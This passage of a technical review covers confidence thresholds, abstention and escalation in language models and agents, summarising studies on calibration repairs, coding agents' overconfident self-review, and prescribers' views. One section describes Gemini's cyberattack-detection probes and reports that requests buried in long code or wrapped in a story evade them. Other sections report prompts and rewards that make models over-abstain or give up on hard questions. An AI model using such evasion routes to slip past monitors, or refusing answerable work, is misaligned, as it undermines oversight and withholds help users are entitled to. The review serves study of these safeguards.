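GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence in the first round predicted these abstentions far better than the difficulty or subject of the question did. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain. The change was gradual, with ten more percentage points of confidence lowering the chance of abstaining by about 12 points.

A gradual switch makes a leaky threshold. GPT-4o answered 434 questions in the second round and got 134 of them wrong. One can work out how a fixed threshold on the first-round scores would have done. Suppose it releases the 434 highest scores, and $e$ of those answers are wrong. GPT-4o had 637 right answers and 363 wrong ones in the first round, so $203 + e$ right answers stay behind, and every one of them ranks below every released error. The scores had an AUROC of 0.90, and if that holds for these questions, at most a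 tenth of all pairs can be in the wrong order:

$$e\,(203 + e) \le 0.1 \times 637 \times 363$$

This gives at most 81 errors instead of 134. Anyone who can read the token probabilities is therefore probably better off applying the threshold outside the model.

Kumaran and colleagues also changed confidence directly, in Gemma 3 27B. They took the model's hidden states from 25 questions where it strongly preferred an answer to abstaining and from 25 where it barely did, and computed the average difference. Adding this vector to the hidden states on new questions raised confidence, and subtracting it lowered confidence. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions at the lowest setting and 7.0% at the highest. The accuracy of its answers fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, but wrong answers rose from about 14% to 43% of all questions because the model answered many more questions.

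In this experiment, confidence and willingness to answer are hard to separate. The vector comes from the gap between the best answer and the abstain option, so it may encode a preference for answering that is separate from confidence. The analysis that attributes two thirds of the effect to confidence has the same weakness, because its measure of confidence includes the probability of abstaining.

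A prompt can also state a confidence threshold, such as "answer only if you are more than 80% confident", but it needs testing just as code does. The wording that Kumaran and colleagues used for GPT-4o barely worked in Gemma, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the stated threshold reached 80%. They then tried 20 paraphrases with a threshold of 100%, at which the model should almost always abstain, and only 13 produced abstention rates above 80%.

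### Abstention that depends on the prompt

Models sometimes abstain more simply because they are given the option. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three commercial models logic problems whose correct answer was always "True" or "False", then added "Unknown" as a third option. The models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by 19.8 points. Replacing "Unknown" with a random word such as "Cerulean" had almost the same effect, and one model's output described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty.

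Ling and colleagues reran the problems on which the models had abstained, without the extra option, and the models got about 66% right. They conclude that the models could have answered these problems, but random guessing would get 50% right. If a model always gets a share $k$ of the problems right and guesses on the rest, then $k + (1-k)/2 = 0.66$, so $k$ is about a third. A system with a threshold of 0.80 would be right to withhold answers that are correct 66% of the time.

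The models also abstained much more often on problems they were likely to get wrong. In the published figures, averaged over models and datasets, wrong answers fell from 21% to 6% of all problems when the models could abstain, and accuracy among the answers given rose from 79% to 91%. The option may still have made them too cautious.

The reasons the models gave when asked why they had abstained were less reliable. In at least 94.6% of cases they said the problem couldn't be answered, and they hardly ever said it was too hard for them. A reviewer who is told that a problem can't be answered may close the case without looking further.

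On ordinary multiple-choice questions, the same option to abstain had little effect, and no model abstained on more than 7.4% of the questions in any set. GPT-4o abstained much more often in the study by Kumaran and colleagues, which also used multiple-choice questions, but those were harder and came with a warning. Abstention rates from different prompts are therefore not comparable, even for the same model.

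An earlier turn in the conversation can lower the abstention rate. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) tested four open models on hard research questions that they had previously got wrong without any sources. In the part on abstention, the models had no search tools and were given passages on the right topic that did not contain the answer, so declining was usually the sensible response. In one condition, the conversation also included the model's own earlier wrong answer, written as "The answer is" followed by the answer.

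That one sentence cut abstention by 31.9 points in Gemma 4 31B and by 6.7 points in gpt-oss-120b. Gemma had abstained on 383 questions without it. With it, Gemma still abstained on 190 of these, repeated the wrong answer on 160, gave a different wrong answer on 31 and failed to finish two. The earlier turn did most of its harm when the passages lacked the answer, which is when abstention matters most. When the passages contained the answer, Gemma lost only 1.1 points of accuracy.

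An insistent user had the opposite effect in two models. When the user claimed to be certain of the wrong answer and asked for confirmation, abstention rose by 41.3 points in gpt-oss and 21.1 in Qwen3.5. Pagadala and colleagues point out that a model may have been unable to confirm the claim, which counts as abstaining under their rules. A fourth model, Nemotron, almost never abstained under any condition, so a system built on it would need an external threshold.

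### Coding agents that review their own work

The threshold matters more for software agents because one decision to accept or escalate covers a whole task. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a test that uses problems from real software projects and often requires changes to several files. A second agent using the same model then read the finished code, without being able to run it, and estimated the chance that it was correct. In another version, the prompt told this reviewer to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

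| Model | Predicted success | Actual success | AUROC, plain review | AUROC, bug-finding review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Kaddour and colleagues had hoped to use confidence estimates to send doubtful code to human reviewers and let the rest through. With a threshold of 0.7, a plain review would have let through 72% of the failed attempts. The bug-finding review lowered this to 45%, but cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

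The bug-finding prompt lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates by 11 points for working code and 12 points for broken code. Because these drops are nearly equal, changing the threshold could have had the same effect without the new prompt. Fitting a simple correction to the plain estimates reduced ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. But with an AUROC of 0.58, even a well-calibrated score is little help in choosing which code a person should read.

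The other two models lowered their estimates more for broken code than for working code: Gemini by 18 points versus 5, and Opus by 16 versus 8. This kind of change improves a ranking, but with 100 tasks neither difference is statistically significant.

Two other rules also fail on these data. Calling a person when the agent's confidence drops partway through a task would mostly interrupt at random. Confidence dropped in 71% of the Codex runs and 97% of the Opus runs, but successful and failed runs stayed within 5 points of each other on average. Trusting a prediction when several models agree is also unreliable. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. The successors to these models may judge themselves better, but a team should check that on its own tasks before it lets an agent approve its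 own code.

### Escalating on internal signals

*LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent's hidden states to decide when it needs help, instead of asking the agent how sure it is. A small open model operates a computer by clicking and typing, and hands the task over to Claude Opus 5 when the small model's hidden states look like those from past failures.

The small model first attempts a set of practice tasks, and the system stores its hidden states along with the outcomes. For a new hidden state $h$, the score is

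$$u(h) = d^2_{\text{pass}}(h) - d^2_{\text{fail}}(h)$$

where $d_{\text{pass}}$ and $d_{\text{fail}}$ are the distances to the average state in successful and failed attempts. (They are Mahalanobis distances, which give less weight to directions in which the states vary a lot anyway.) A high score means the new state is closer to the failures. The system checks the score once after reading the task and again after every action, and the first score above a threshold triggers the handover.

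The thresholds come from a budget. If a developer wants to escalate a share $p$ of all tasks, and a share $p_0$ of them at the start, then the later checks should catch a share

$$p_1 = \frac{p - p_0}{1 - p_0}$$

of the remaining ones. For an overall rate of 60% with 40% at the start, $p_1$ is one third. The threshold for the later checks uses the highest score in each practice task, because a single high score is enough to trigger a handover. A threshold that one action in twenty exceeds would escalate most long tasks sooner or later.

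With Qwen3.5-35B as the small model, the system completed 73.66% of tasks in OSWorld, a test of everyday computer use. Opus 5 alone completed 72.90%. These percentages are consistent with 193 and 191 of 262 tasks, so the two effectively tied, but the combined system cost 19.2% less. It escalated 64.1% of the tasks to Opus 5. Escalating a similar share at random gave a success rate of 61.72%.

After a handover, the small model keeps monitoring, and Opus has to reconsider its next action if the small model's score gets too high. Without this step, success was 67.94%, about 6 points above random handovers. Choosing when to escalate therefore accounted for about half of the 12-point advantage, and monitoring afterwards accounted for the rest.

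The underlying score performs only modestly. Wang and colleagues report its AUROC for two small models, at 0.75 and 0.60 at the start of a task and 0.61 and 0.58 during it. At the start, token probabilities did better than the score in one of the two models. A mediocre ranking can still save money when a wrong escalation costs only a few cents, but it would be much less acceptable if the unescalated failures did serious harm.

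The score also predicts only whether the small model will fail, while escalation helps only if Opus would succeed. Escalating tasks that both models fail wastes the budget, as does sending a person cases they can't resolve. Internal signals also need testing against surface changes, because *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) found that ordinary typos can shift probe scores too.

### Sending only uncertain cases to a costlier check

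Google DeepMind has published details of a two-stage monitor for Gemini. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A large language model can do this by reading every prompt, but at great expense. A probe on Gemini's hidden states costs next to nothing, since Gemini computes those states anyway. The monitor combines them by using two thresholds on the probe's score $s$:

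$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{allow} & s \le \tau_1 \\ \text{ask the large model} & \tau_1 < s < \tau_2 \\ \text{flag} & s \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

When the roughly 8% of prompts in the middle band went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone. Kramár and colleagues report that the combination could beat Flash at roughly one fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error are wide, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. Sending more prompts to Flash eventually made the results worse, because Flash also replaced some of the probe's correct answers with wrong ones.

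They chose the thresholds by weighting each kind of mistake. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and a monitor that keeps interrupting normal users would be useless. A false alarm on a legitimate security question counted less than half as much as a missed attack. Anyone who copies the design for another purpose has to choose new weights. For a system that releases medical answers, a missed error should probably have the highest weight.

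This setup is weakest when the probe is confidently wrong, because those prompts never reach the second stage. One standard probe missed about 10% of attacks in short prompts but 88% when the request was surrounded by hundreds of thousands of tokens of harmless code. Widening the middle band would help only with scores that fall inside it. Kramár and colleagues instead redesigned the probe to look for the most suspicious short stretch of text, which cut misses in long prompts to 3%. The redesigned probe still missed 42% of deliberate attacks that hid the request in a story, while Flash missed 21%.

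The same layout works for confidence in answers. The system releases answers with high scores, withholds those with low scores and sends the rest for a second opinion. In the example at the start of this section, a band from 0.50 to 0.80 would send all 400 hard answers for a second opinion. The format change would push 200 of them above 0.80, so they would go straight to the user.

### What prescribers say about escalation

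In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 136 American clinicians with the authority to prescribe drugs, who would be the ones to receive escalated cases. The survey asked about AI systems that issue prescriptions on their own and halt when confidence falls below a threshold. When asked how much this halting mechanism mattered, 67.4% chose the strongest answer, that they would not permit AI prescribing without it.

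The clinicians also rated two versions of escalation against a system that never escalates, on a scale from 1 (much worse for patients) to 5 (much better). Escalation averaged 3.71 with calibrated confidence and 2.06 with uncalibrated confidence, so on average they rated the uncalibrated version worse than no escalation. Presumably they feared that people would rely on a safeguard that doesn't work.

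Respondents didn't agree on who should set the threshold. Regulators, clinical boards and similar bodies together got 59.5% of the votes, and AI companies got 5.3%. What respondents wanted an escalated case to show depended on why the system was uncertain, which a single confidence number can't convey. If several treatments were reasonable, 71.0% wanted to see the options with their confidence scores. If the system had data on too few similar patients, only 36.9% wanted the options and scores, and 46.9% preferred the patient's data with no recommendation.

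Most respondents came from one university hospital system, and the survey measured opinions about hypothetical systems, not patient outcomes. It is still a useful guide to what reviewers will accept. At most 5% of respondents supported new prescriptions without a clinician's sign-off. Support was highest, at 23.5%, for refills of low-risk drugs in patients without complex conditions.

### Choosing thresholds, audits and triggers

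A system that accepts several prompt formats needs a separate threshold for each. Suppose easy and hard answers score 0.90 and 0.60 in one format, and 0.97 and 0.92 in another. A threshold of 0.80 in the first format and 0.95 in the second would separate easy answers from hard ones. No single threshold would work for both, because any threshold low enough to release the easy answers in the first format would also release the hard answers in the second. Small changes within a format can matter too. In a test by Meyer and colleagues, rewording a P(True) prompt moved 4% to 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.80.

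The prompt format can also affect how well a threshold works. Kim and Kang computed the average error rate over all levels of coverage, keeping the most confident answers first. For the same answers, this average was 0.496 when they measured token confidence after the bare question and 0.392 when they measured it after the prompt that had produced the answers. They also warn that a model gives lower token confidence to answers it did not produce, so a threshold that fits its own answers will be too strict when it checks work from another source.

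To set the threshold for a format, one marks a sample of answers in that format and picks the lowest score at which selective risk meets the target. The sample needs enough answers above the threshold to estimate that risk precisely. If 300 released answers have an error rate of 5%, the 95% confidence interval still extends about 2.5 percentage points either side. A new format has no marked answers, so the cautious default is to send all its cases to a person until there are enough.

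A team that reviews only the cases below the threshold will miss confident errors, but it can find them by auditing a random sample of released answers. In the opening example, a reviewer might check 100 released answers and raise an alarm if 10 or more are wrong. At the original error rate of 5%, about 3% of audits would trigger the alarm by chance. At 16.25%, 97% would trigger it. The sample must be drawn at random from the whole range above the threshold, because the errors may have moved to the highest scores, as in the last column of the table. It also helps to check a few extra answers in any range of scores that suddenly fills up. For example, twenty answers from the new group at 0.85 would contain about ten errors.

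Auditors should judge an answer before they see its score. LaRocco and colleagues cite several studies of automation bias, clinicians' tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong, and a displayed confidence of 0.95 could well sway auditors in the same way. Auditing some withheld answers also helps. In the study by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o's abstentions cut its correct answers from 637 to 300, a loss that auditors would miss if they checked only the released answers.

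The threshold should also depend on what an error costs. If a review costs $c_r$, an error costs $c_e$ and reviewers catch every error, releasing an answer with confidence $p$ is cheaper on average when $(1-p)\,c_e < c_r$. The threshold is then

$$\tau = 1 - \frac{c_r}{c_e}$$

If a review costs $5 and an error costs $25, the threshold $\tau$ is 0.80, as in the example. The format change then saves $1,000 by avoiding 200 reviews but adds $2,500 in errors. If an error costs $500, the threshold rises to 0.99.

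For an error that costs $50,000, the formula gives a threshold of 0.9999, and a test with a few thousand questions is too small to show whether answers with that score are wrong once in ten thousand times or once in a thousand. Such cases should go to a person whatever the score. The rule for choosing them can use a fact about the request, such as the class of drug, the size of a payment or whether an action is reversible. The prescribers made much the same distinction, between refills of low-risk drugs and everything else. Such a rule also keeps working when confidence rises for no good reason. If 50 of the 200 answers that rose to 0.85 concerned high-risk drugs, a person would still see all 50.

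## Ways to repair the score, and what each one fixes

When errors have the highest scores, no threshold can separate them from correct answers, so the developer has to change the score itself. The easiest repairs raise or lower the scores without changing their order. Changing the order requires new information, which can come from the model's hidden states, extra answers or further training.

### Rescaling

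Temperature scaling divides a model's logits by one fitted number $T$, the temperature. If a system keeps only a single confidence value $p$ for each answer, the formula is

$$p_T = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, and one below 1 pushes them away from it. With $T = 3$, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.82 and a score of 0.95 becomes 0.73. Fitting the temperature requires a few hundred marked answers, and applying it takes almost no compute.

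For any positive $T$, $p_T$ rises whenever $p$ rises. An answer that ranked above another before rescaling still does so afterwards, so AUROC can't change. (Dividing the separate logits of three or more options can still reorder questions, as with sharpened logits.)

Yadav and colleagues compared rescaling with other repairs on LLaDA, the diffusion model whose confidence stayed near 0.98 when they swapped characters in mathematics problems. They fitted the scoring methods on 200 marked problems and tested them on 400 others, all with swapped characters.

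| Repair | Answers generated | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.610 | 0.575 | 0.372 |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 0.133 | 0.575 | 0.372 |
| Detector of damaged text | 1 | 0.012 | 0.533 | 0.372 |
| Training to match clean outputs | 1 | 0.581 | 0.637 | 0.405 |
| Readout of hidden states | 1 | 0.123 | 0.665 | 0.372 |
| Agreement with one extra sample | 2 | 0.394 | 0.711 | 0.372 |
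| Readout plus one extra sample | 2 | 0.181 | 0.754 | 0.372 |
| Agreement with two extra samples | 3 | 0.286 | 0.771 | 0.372 |
| Agreement with ten extra samples | 11 | 0.117 | 0.842 | 0.372 |

Temperature scaling removed most of the calibration error without changing the ranking of answers by confidence. It also cut the share of errors with confidence above 0.95 from 99.2% to 0.4%, which would look like a major safety improvement despite the unchanged ranking.

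The remaining ECE of 0.133 probably comes from the temperature scaling formula, which can lower a high score to 0.5 but no further. Only 37.2% of the answers were right, which leaves a gap of about 0.13. Platt scaling avoids this limit by adding a fitted constant inside $\sigma$.

The damaged-text detector had the best ECE, even though it could detect altered questions but not wrong answers. Every question in the test had swapped characters, so the detector gave them all nearly the same score, which happened to match the average accuracy.

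As Kim and Kang's test showed, a correction fitted in one prompt format can do harm in another.

### Reading the hidden states

For the readout in the table, Yadav and colleagues averaged LLaDA's hidden states over the answer's tokens at one layer and trained a logistic regression probe to predict whether the answer was right. When they kept only the more confident half of the answers, the error rate was 57.5% with the original score and 49.5% with the readout. The same method raised Llama 3's AUROC from 0.628 to 0.721, so it isn't specific to diffusion models.

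The readout generates no extra text, and it still worked with as few as 25 marked examples. It carried over from swapped characters to keyboard typos and inserted characters, but not well to new tasks. Even when retrained for each task, it improved the ranking on only five of eleven benchmarks, and it lowered AUROC by 0.070 on one set of pronoun puzzles. Results also varied with the random placement of the typos, and on the mathematics problems the readout helped in three of four repetitions. A team should therefore test such a probe on its own questions before relying on it.

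### Sampling more answers

One extra sample improved LLaDA's ranking more than the readout did. With one extra sample, the score depends only on whether the two answers match, so an AUROC of 0.711 means right answers were repeated about 42 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Ten extra samples raised AUROC to 0.842 and lowered ECE to 0.117, but took eleven times the compute of a plain answer. Semantic entropy with the same ten samples reached an AUROC of 0.791.

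Combining the readout with one sample gave 0.754, nearly as good as two samples without it. With three extra samples, adding the readout no longer helped. For a developer who can generate several answers per question, sampling alone is simpler and needs no access to the model's internals.

### Asking in several ways

The extra answers can also come from reworded questions. One option is to keep the original answer, score it after each wording and average the scores. If each wording moves the score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.15, the average over nine wordings has a standard deviation of 0.15/√9, or 0.05. Any shift that all nine wordings share remains in full. For example, if none of them asks for a short answer, the average will stay as low as Kim and Kang's scores after the bare question. Averaging can make a score steadier and may improve how scores rank answers, but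 it doesn't correct scores that are too high or too low overall.

Averaging stated confidence may achieve even less. Liu and colleagues gave each of four small models the same prompt three times, took the most frequent answer and averaged its stated confidence. Mean ECE across the models was 0.395, compared with 0.405 for a single query, and AUROC was practically the same. The test used repeated samples instead of rewordings, but rewordings are likely to have a similar problem because averaging inflated scores still gives an inflated score.

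The other option is to let the model answer every wording and treat disagreement as the warning. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, gave models seven versions of each problem. These included a paraphrase, a change in the order of the premises, a dialogue, a table of answer options and a Chinese translation. With $K$ versions and answers $\hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_K$, their consistency score is the share of pairs that agree:

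$$\text{PC} = \frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = \hat{y}_j]$$

Missing answers count as disagreement in PC. Across seven versions of one algebra problem, Qwen3-8B answered E twice and A three times, and gave no readable answer to the other two. Only 4 of the 21 pairs of versions agreed, so PC was 0.19. The model had correctly answered E to the original problem.

Bao and colleagues compared these scores with each problem's difficulty, measured as the share of other models that got it wrong. On two sets of competition mathematics, the rank correlation between inconsistency and difficulty was 0.56 and 0.53. The correlation was 0.51 on both sets for semantic entropy, and 0.26 and 0.24 for average token entropy. Rewording therefore tracked difficulty only slightly better than ordinary repeated sampling. Inconsistency also correlated with difficulty on reading comprehension,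 logic and general knowledge.

A problem's difficulty is different from the chance that a particular answer to it is wrong. In one example from the study, Qwen3-8B answered all seven versions of a problem correctly but got the original wrong. PC was still a perfect 1.0 because the formula leaves out the original answer. A system that returns the original answer should instead count how many versions agree with it, which would have given zero here.

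Bao and colleagues also used PC to decide when two small models should pass a question to GPT-5.5. They passed on questions in a middle band of PC scores, since a strong model often fails on the hardest problems too. This rule beat the best simpler rule by 0.3 to 4.4 percentage points. Each model had 280 test questions, so the gain in three of the four settings was two questions or fewer.

### When the model repeats its mistake

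Agreement works because a guess is unlikely to come out the same way every time. If a model gives a particular wrong answer to each version with probability $r$, independently, all $K$ versions agree on it with probability $r^K$. With seven versions, that probability is about 0.00006 for a blind guess among four options and 0.87 for a false belief that the model repeats 98% of the time. More samples or rewordings hardly help with the false belief, because the model's answer rarely changes.

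A right answer can be fragile too, even when every sample agrees on it. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) took 995 questions that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 samples. Adding misleading context reduced accuracy to 33.8%. Misleading context is a much stronger perturbation than a surface change, but sample agreement could not predict which answers would survive it.

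Xu and colleagues therefore asked about related facts. If the question is who was the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union, the neighbouring questions might concern his career. Let $\hat{p}^*$ be the share of right answers to the main question and $\hat{p}_i$ the share for neighbour $i$ of $m$. The neighbourhood score is

$$S = \hat{p}^* \prod_{i=1}^{m} \hat{p}_i^{\,1/m}$$

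A model that always answers the main question correctly, but gets two neighbours right 90% and 40% of the time, scores 0.60.

To test the score, Xu and colleagues took questions that the models had answered with perfect agreement and added messages from simulated peers that pointed to a wrong answer. In three standard models, accuracy fell by between 16% and 19% on questions with the top 35% of neighbourhood scores, and by between 26% and 29% on those with the bottom 35%. In a reasoning model, it fell by 11% and 23%, respectively.

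All these answers were right to begin with, so the experiment doesn't show that the score can expose a mistake a model keeps repeating. Computing the score requires the right answers to the main question and to about eight neighbours, and the study's sampling takes more than 100 calls per fact. The method could suit an audit of a fixed list of facts that a system must get right, but not a live question whose answer nobody has checked.

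### Training for invariance

One can also train the model to give every version of an input the same score, instead of asking it several times. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, did this for guard models, which estimate the probability that a chatbot's reply is safe. One guard model gave a polite refusal a safety score of 0.98 and a reworded refusal a score of 0.41.

Their method needs no human labels. A language model writes paraphrases of each reply and discards those whose meaning it judges to be different. The guard model scores the rest, the software picks one target $\hat{p}$ for the whole set, and training reduces the average distance from it:

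$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|p_i - \hat{p}|$$

The target matters because a model can be consistent but wrong. Using the mean made scores steadier but tended to push them towards "safe" and lowered accuracy. Pinneri and Louizos got better results with a target that depends on the shape of the distribution. If a few paraphrases look much safer than the others, the target is the 25th percentile, which keeps it near the less safe majority.

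After the repairs, paraphrasing flipped the verdict much less often in all six guard models, but calibration improved in only four. The table lists expected calibration error (ECE) before and after each repair.

| Guard model | Original | Temperature scaling | Paraphrase training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 1B | 0.287 | 0.181 | 0.186 | 0.120 |
| LLaMA Guard 8B | 0.256 | 0.174 | 0.182 | 0.118 |
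| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.047 | 0.056 | 0.090 | 0.073 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0.130 | 0.045 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.484 | 0.322 | 0.428 | 0.220 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.484 | 0.385 | 0.444 | 0.237 |

Pinneri and Louizos report ECE reductions of up to 40%, but the largest in these figures is 35%, and both Granite models got worse. The combination was best in five of the six. The comparison is somewhat unfair to temperature scaling because the temperature search stopped at 5, and four of the original models reached that limit.

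Training did more than rescale the scores. Accuracy rose in most of the models, which temperature scaling could not have achieved because it can't move a score across 0.5. Without AUROC figures, though, it is unclear how much the ranking improved. The gains were uneven on styles absent from training, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. In three of the six models, paraphrases in these styles flipped more of the confident "safe" verdicts after training than before.

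Paraphrase training can also teach a model to ignore real differences in meaning. One pair in the study matches a sentence about people having to return to their "national jurisdictions" with "They should go back to their own country." The second could easily be hostile and the first is not, so a good guard model might well score them differently. Pinneri and Louizos tested their paraphrase judge on sentence pairs that people had rated, and only 64% of the pairs it accepted at its basic setting were close in meaning.

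### Copying the old overconfidence

A related method trains the model to respond to a damaged question $\tilde{q}$ as it originally responded to the clean question $q$. Yadav and colleagues minimized

$$L(\theta) = \text{KL}\bigl(f_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid q)\,\|\,f_\theta(\cdot \mid \tilde{q})\bigr)$$

where KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are, $f_{\theta_0}$ is the original model and $f_\theta$ is the one in training. The trap is that the target includes the original model's confidence. LLaDA was already badly overconfident on the clean problems, and training passed that on. Accuracy on the damaged problems rose from 0.372 to 0.405, but ECE remained at 0.581, which implies an average confidence of about 0.99.

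Yadav and colleagues conclude that this training restores accuracy but not ranking, though their figures show that ranking partly recovered. AUROC rose from 0.575 to 0.637, about two thirds of the way back to its value on clean problems, although some of the answers had also changed. The level of the scores hardly improved. Adversarial training avoids this problem if its target is the correct label.

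Liu and colleagues also used correctness to set the target in NOVA, their method for search-based systems. Two of its rules are that an irrelevant passage should change neither the answer nor the confidence, and that the model should fall back on its own knowledge when passages conflict. The model answered each training question several times, each time judging every passage before giving its answer and confidence. For each question, the researchers kept the responses in which the model judged the passages correctly and followed the rules, and chose the one whose confidence best matched whether its answer was right. They then fine-tuned the model on about 2,000 of these examples.

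The following averages cover four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and four sets of questions.

| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.405 | 0.662 |
| Rules in the prompt, no training | 0.350 | 0.638 |
| Training on answers and confidence only | 0.406 | 0.646 |
| NOVA | 0.296 | 0.730 |

NOVA brought confidence closer to accuracy and made the scores better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. Putting the rules in the prompt gave about half of the reduction in ECE without any training, but it made the ranking slightly worse. Training on the confidence numbers without the reasoning about passages gave no improvement on average. With five passages instead of three, NOVA still reduced ECE by 8 points. An ECE of 0.296 is still far too high for a rule such as "answer only above 90%", so even NOVA's scores would need rescaling.

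Making a model steadier is not always the right aim, since a score that changes with the wording may be a sign of real doubt. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, propose a penalty for instability that the model's uncertainty doesn't reflect:

$$\max\bigl(0,\; S(x) - \lambda H(x)\bigr)$$

Here $S$ is how much the output distribution changes between rewordings, $H$ is the distribution's entropy, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. A model can reduce the penalty by becoming steadier across rewordings or by becoming less confident. The paper doesn't name the models or datasets behind its results, so for now the penalty is only a promising idea.

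### Training stated confidence with rewards

Reinforcement learning lets a model try many responses and makes the ones with high rewards more likely. To train stated confidence, a common reward combines correctness with the Brier score. If $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence, then

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states confidence $c$, the average reward is $p^2 - (c-p)^2$. The reward is highest when $c = p$, and this maximum, $p^2$, is larger for answers that are more likely to be right.

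In practice, the model may learn only to match its average confidence to its average accuracy. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with three rewards of this kind. During training, ECE fell from 0.238–0.258 to 0.078–0.142, but AUROC also fell, from 0.708–0.735 to 0.641–0.680, which means confidence became worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

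They trace the problem to the model's habits before training, when fewer than 5% of its responses stated a confidence below 0.5. Reinforcement learning can only reward values that the model tries. If $\pi_i$ is the probability of stating value $i$, $u_i$ its average reward and $J$ the average over all values, the push on that value's logit $\eta_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

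Training only weakly reinforces a confidence value that the model states 1% of the time, however good that value would be. The value also has only an 8% chance of appearing among the eight attempts at a question. The model can still reduce its calibration error by moving between its usual high values, for instance from 0.95 to 0.85, without learning which answers deserve 0.3.

Their cure, CalibSFT, is a round of ordinary fine-tuning before the rewards begin. The model answers each training question 50 times. If $q$ is the share of right answers, each response gets the target

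$$c^* = \tfrac{1}{2}q + \tfrac{1}{2}z$$

If the model gets a question right 60% of the time, the target confidence is 0.80 for its right answers and 0.30 for its wrong ones. The researchers then selected the same number of examples for each target value, so that the model would train on low scores as often as high ones. They trained its confidence on all the examples but its reasoning only on those with correct answers.

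The table gives averages over eight mathematics benchmarks and eight benchmarks of other kinds, for the Brier reward above.

| Training | Mathematics: ECE | Mathematics: AUROC | Other: ECE | Other: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| Reward only | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then reward | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

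Wang and colleagues tried five reward methods, and starting with CalibSFT improved both measures for all of them. CalibSFT alone worsened the ranking outside mathematics. It also takes a lot of computation, since the 50 attempts per question added up to more than 1.8 million responses.

The reward alone raised AUROC on these benchmarks, although AUROC had fallen during training. Four of the five reward methods did so. The results may differ because most of the methods trained only on questions with a mix of right and wrong attempts, while benchmarks also contain very easy and very hard questions, which are easier to tell apart. The fall during training is therefore a reason to measure ranking on one's own questions, but it doesn't prove that reward training always harms ranking.

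A large drop in ECE can also mean that a model has learned little more than how often it fails. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* illustrates this with an agent in a text-based game.

In that 2026 paper, the agent succeeded on 5.7% of its steps, and reward training lowered its average confidence from 0.475 to between 0.082 and 0.163. Most of the improvement in calibration came from this overall drop. The agent also learned something about which steps would fail, since AUROC early in each task rose by between 0.048 and 0.101, compared with 0.019 for a control that rewarded only the output format.

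Rewards can also make a model attempt fewer questions. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that abstention became more common with some rewards, though not on every dataset. This could happen with the reward above because a model that declines to answer and states a confidence of 0 earns 0, while one that attempts an answer with a 10% chance of success and honestly states that confidence earns only 0.01 on average. Giving up on hard questions therefore loses almost no reward. The same paper found that rewards which favour caution tend to improve calibration but reduce accuracy.

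*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a reward for coverage at chosen levels of selective risk. This reward is closer to what a system with a threshold needs, because coverage depends on how answers to different questions rank against each other. Removing the Brier reward made little difference or helped.

### Choosing a repair

It makes sense to improve the order first and rescale last, since most repairs that change the order also change the level. Both steps need marked answers in the prompt format that the system will use. Developers who can see only a model's text output are limited to rescaling, making extra calls and changing the prompt, for example by attributing the answer to the user.

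| Repair | Cost | Access needed | Corrects the level | Corrects the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature or Platt scaling | A few hundred marked answers | The score | Yes, in one prompt format | No |
| Attributing the answer to the user | One extra call | Text output | Lowers scores that are too high | Unknown |
| Readout of hidden states | Marked answers for each task | Hidden states | Yes, in the diffusion study | On some tasks |
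| Extra samples | One full answer per sample | Text output | Partly, with many samples | Yes, except for repeated mistakes |
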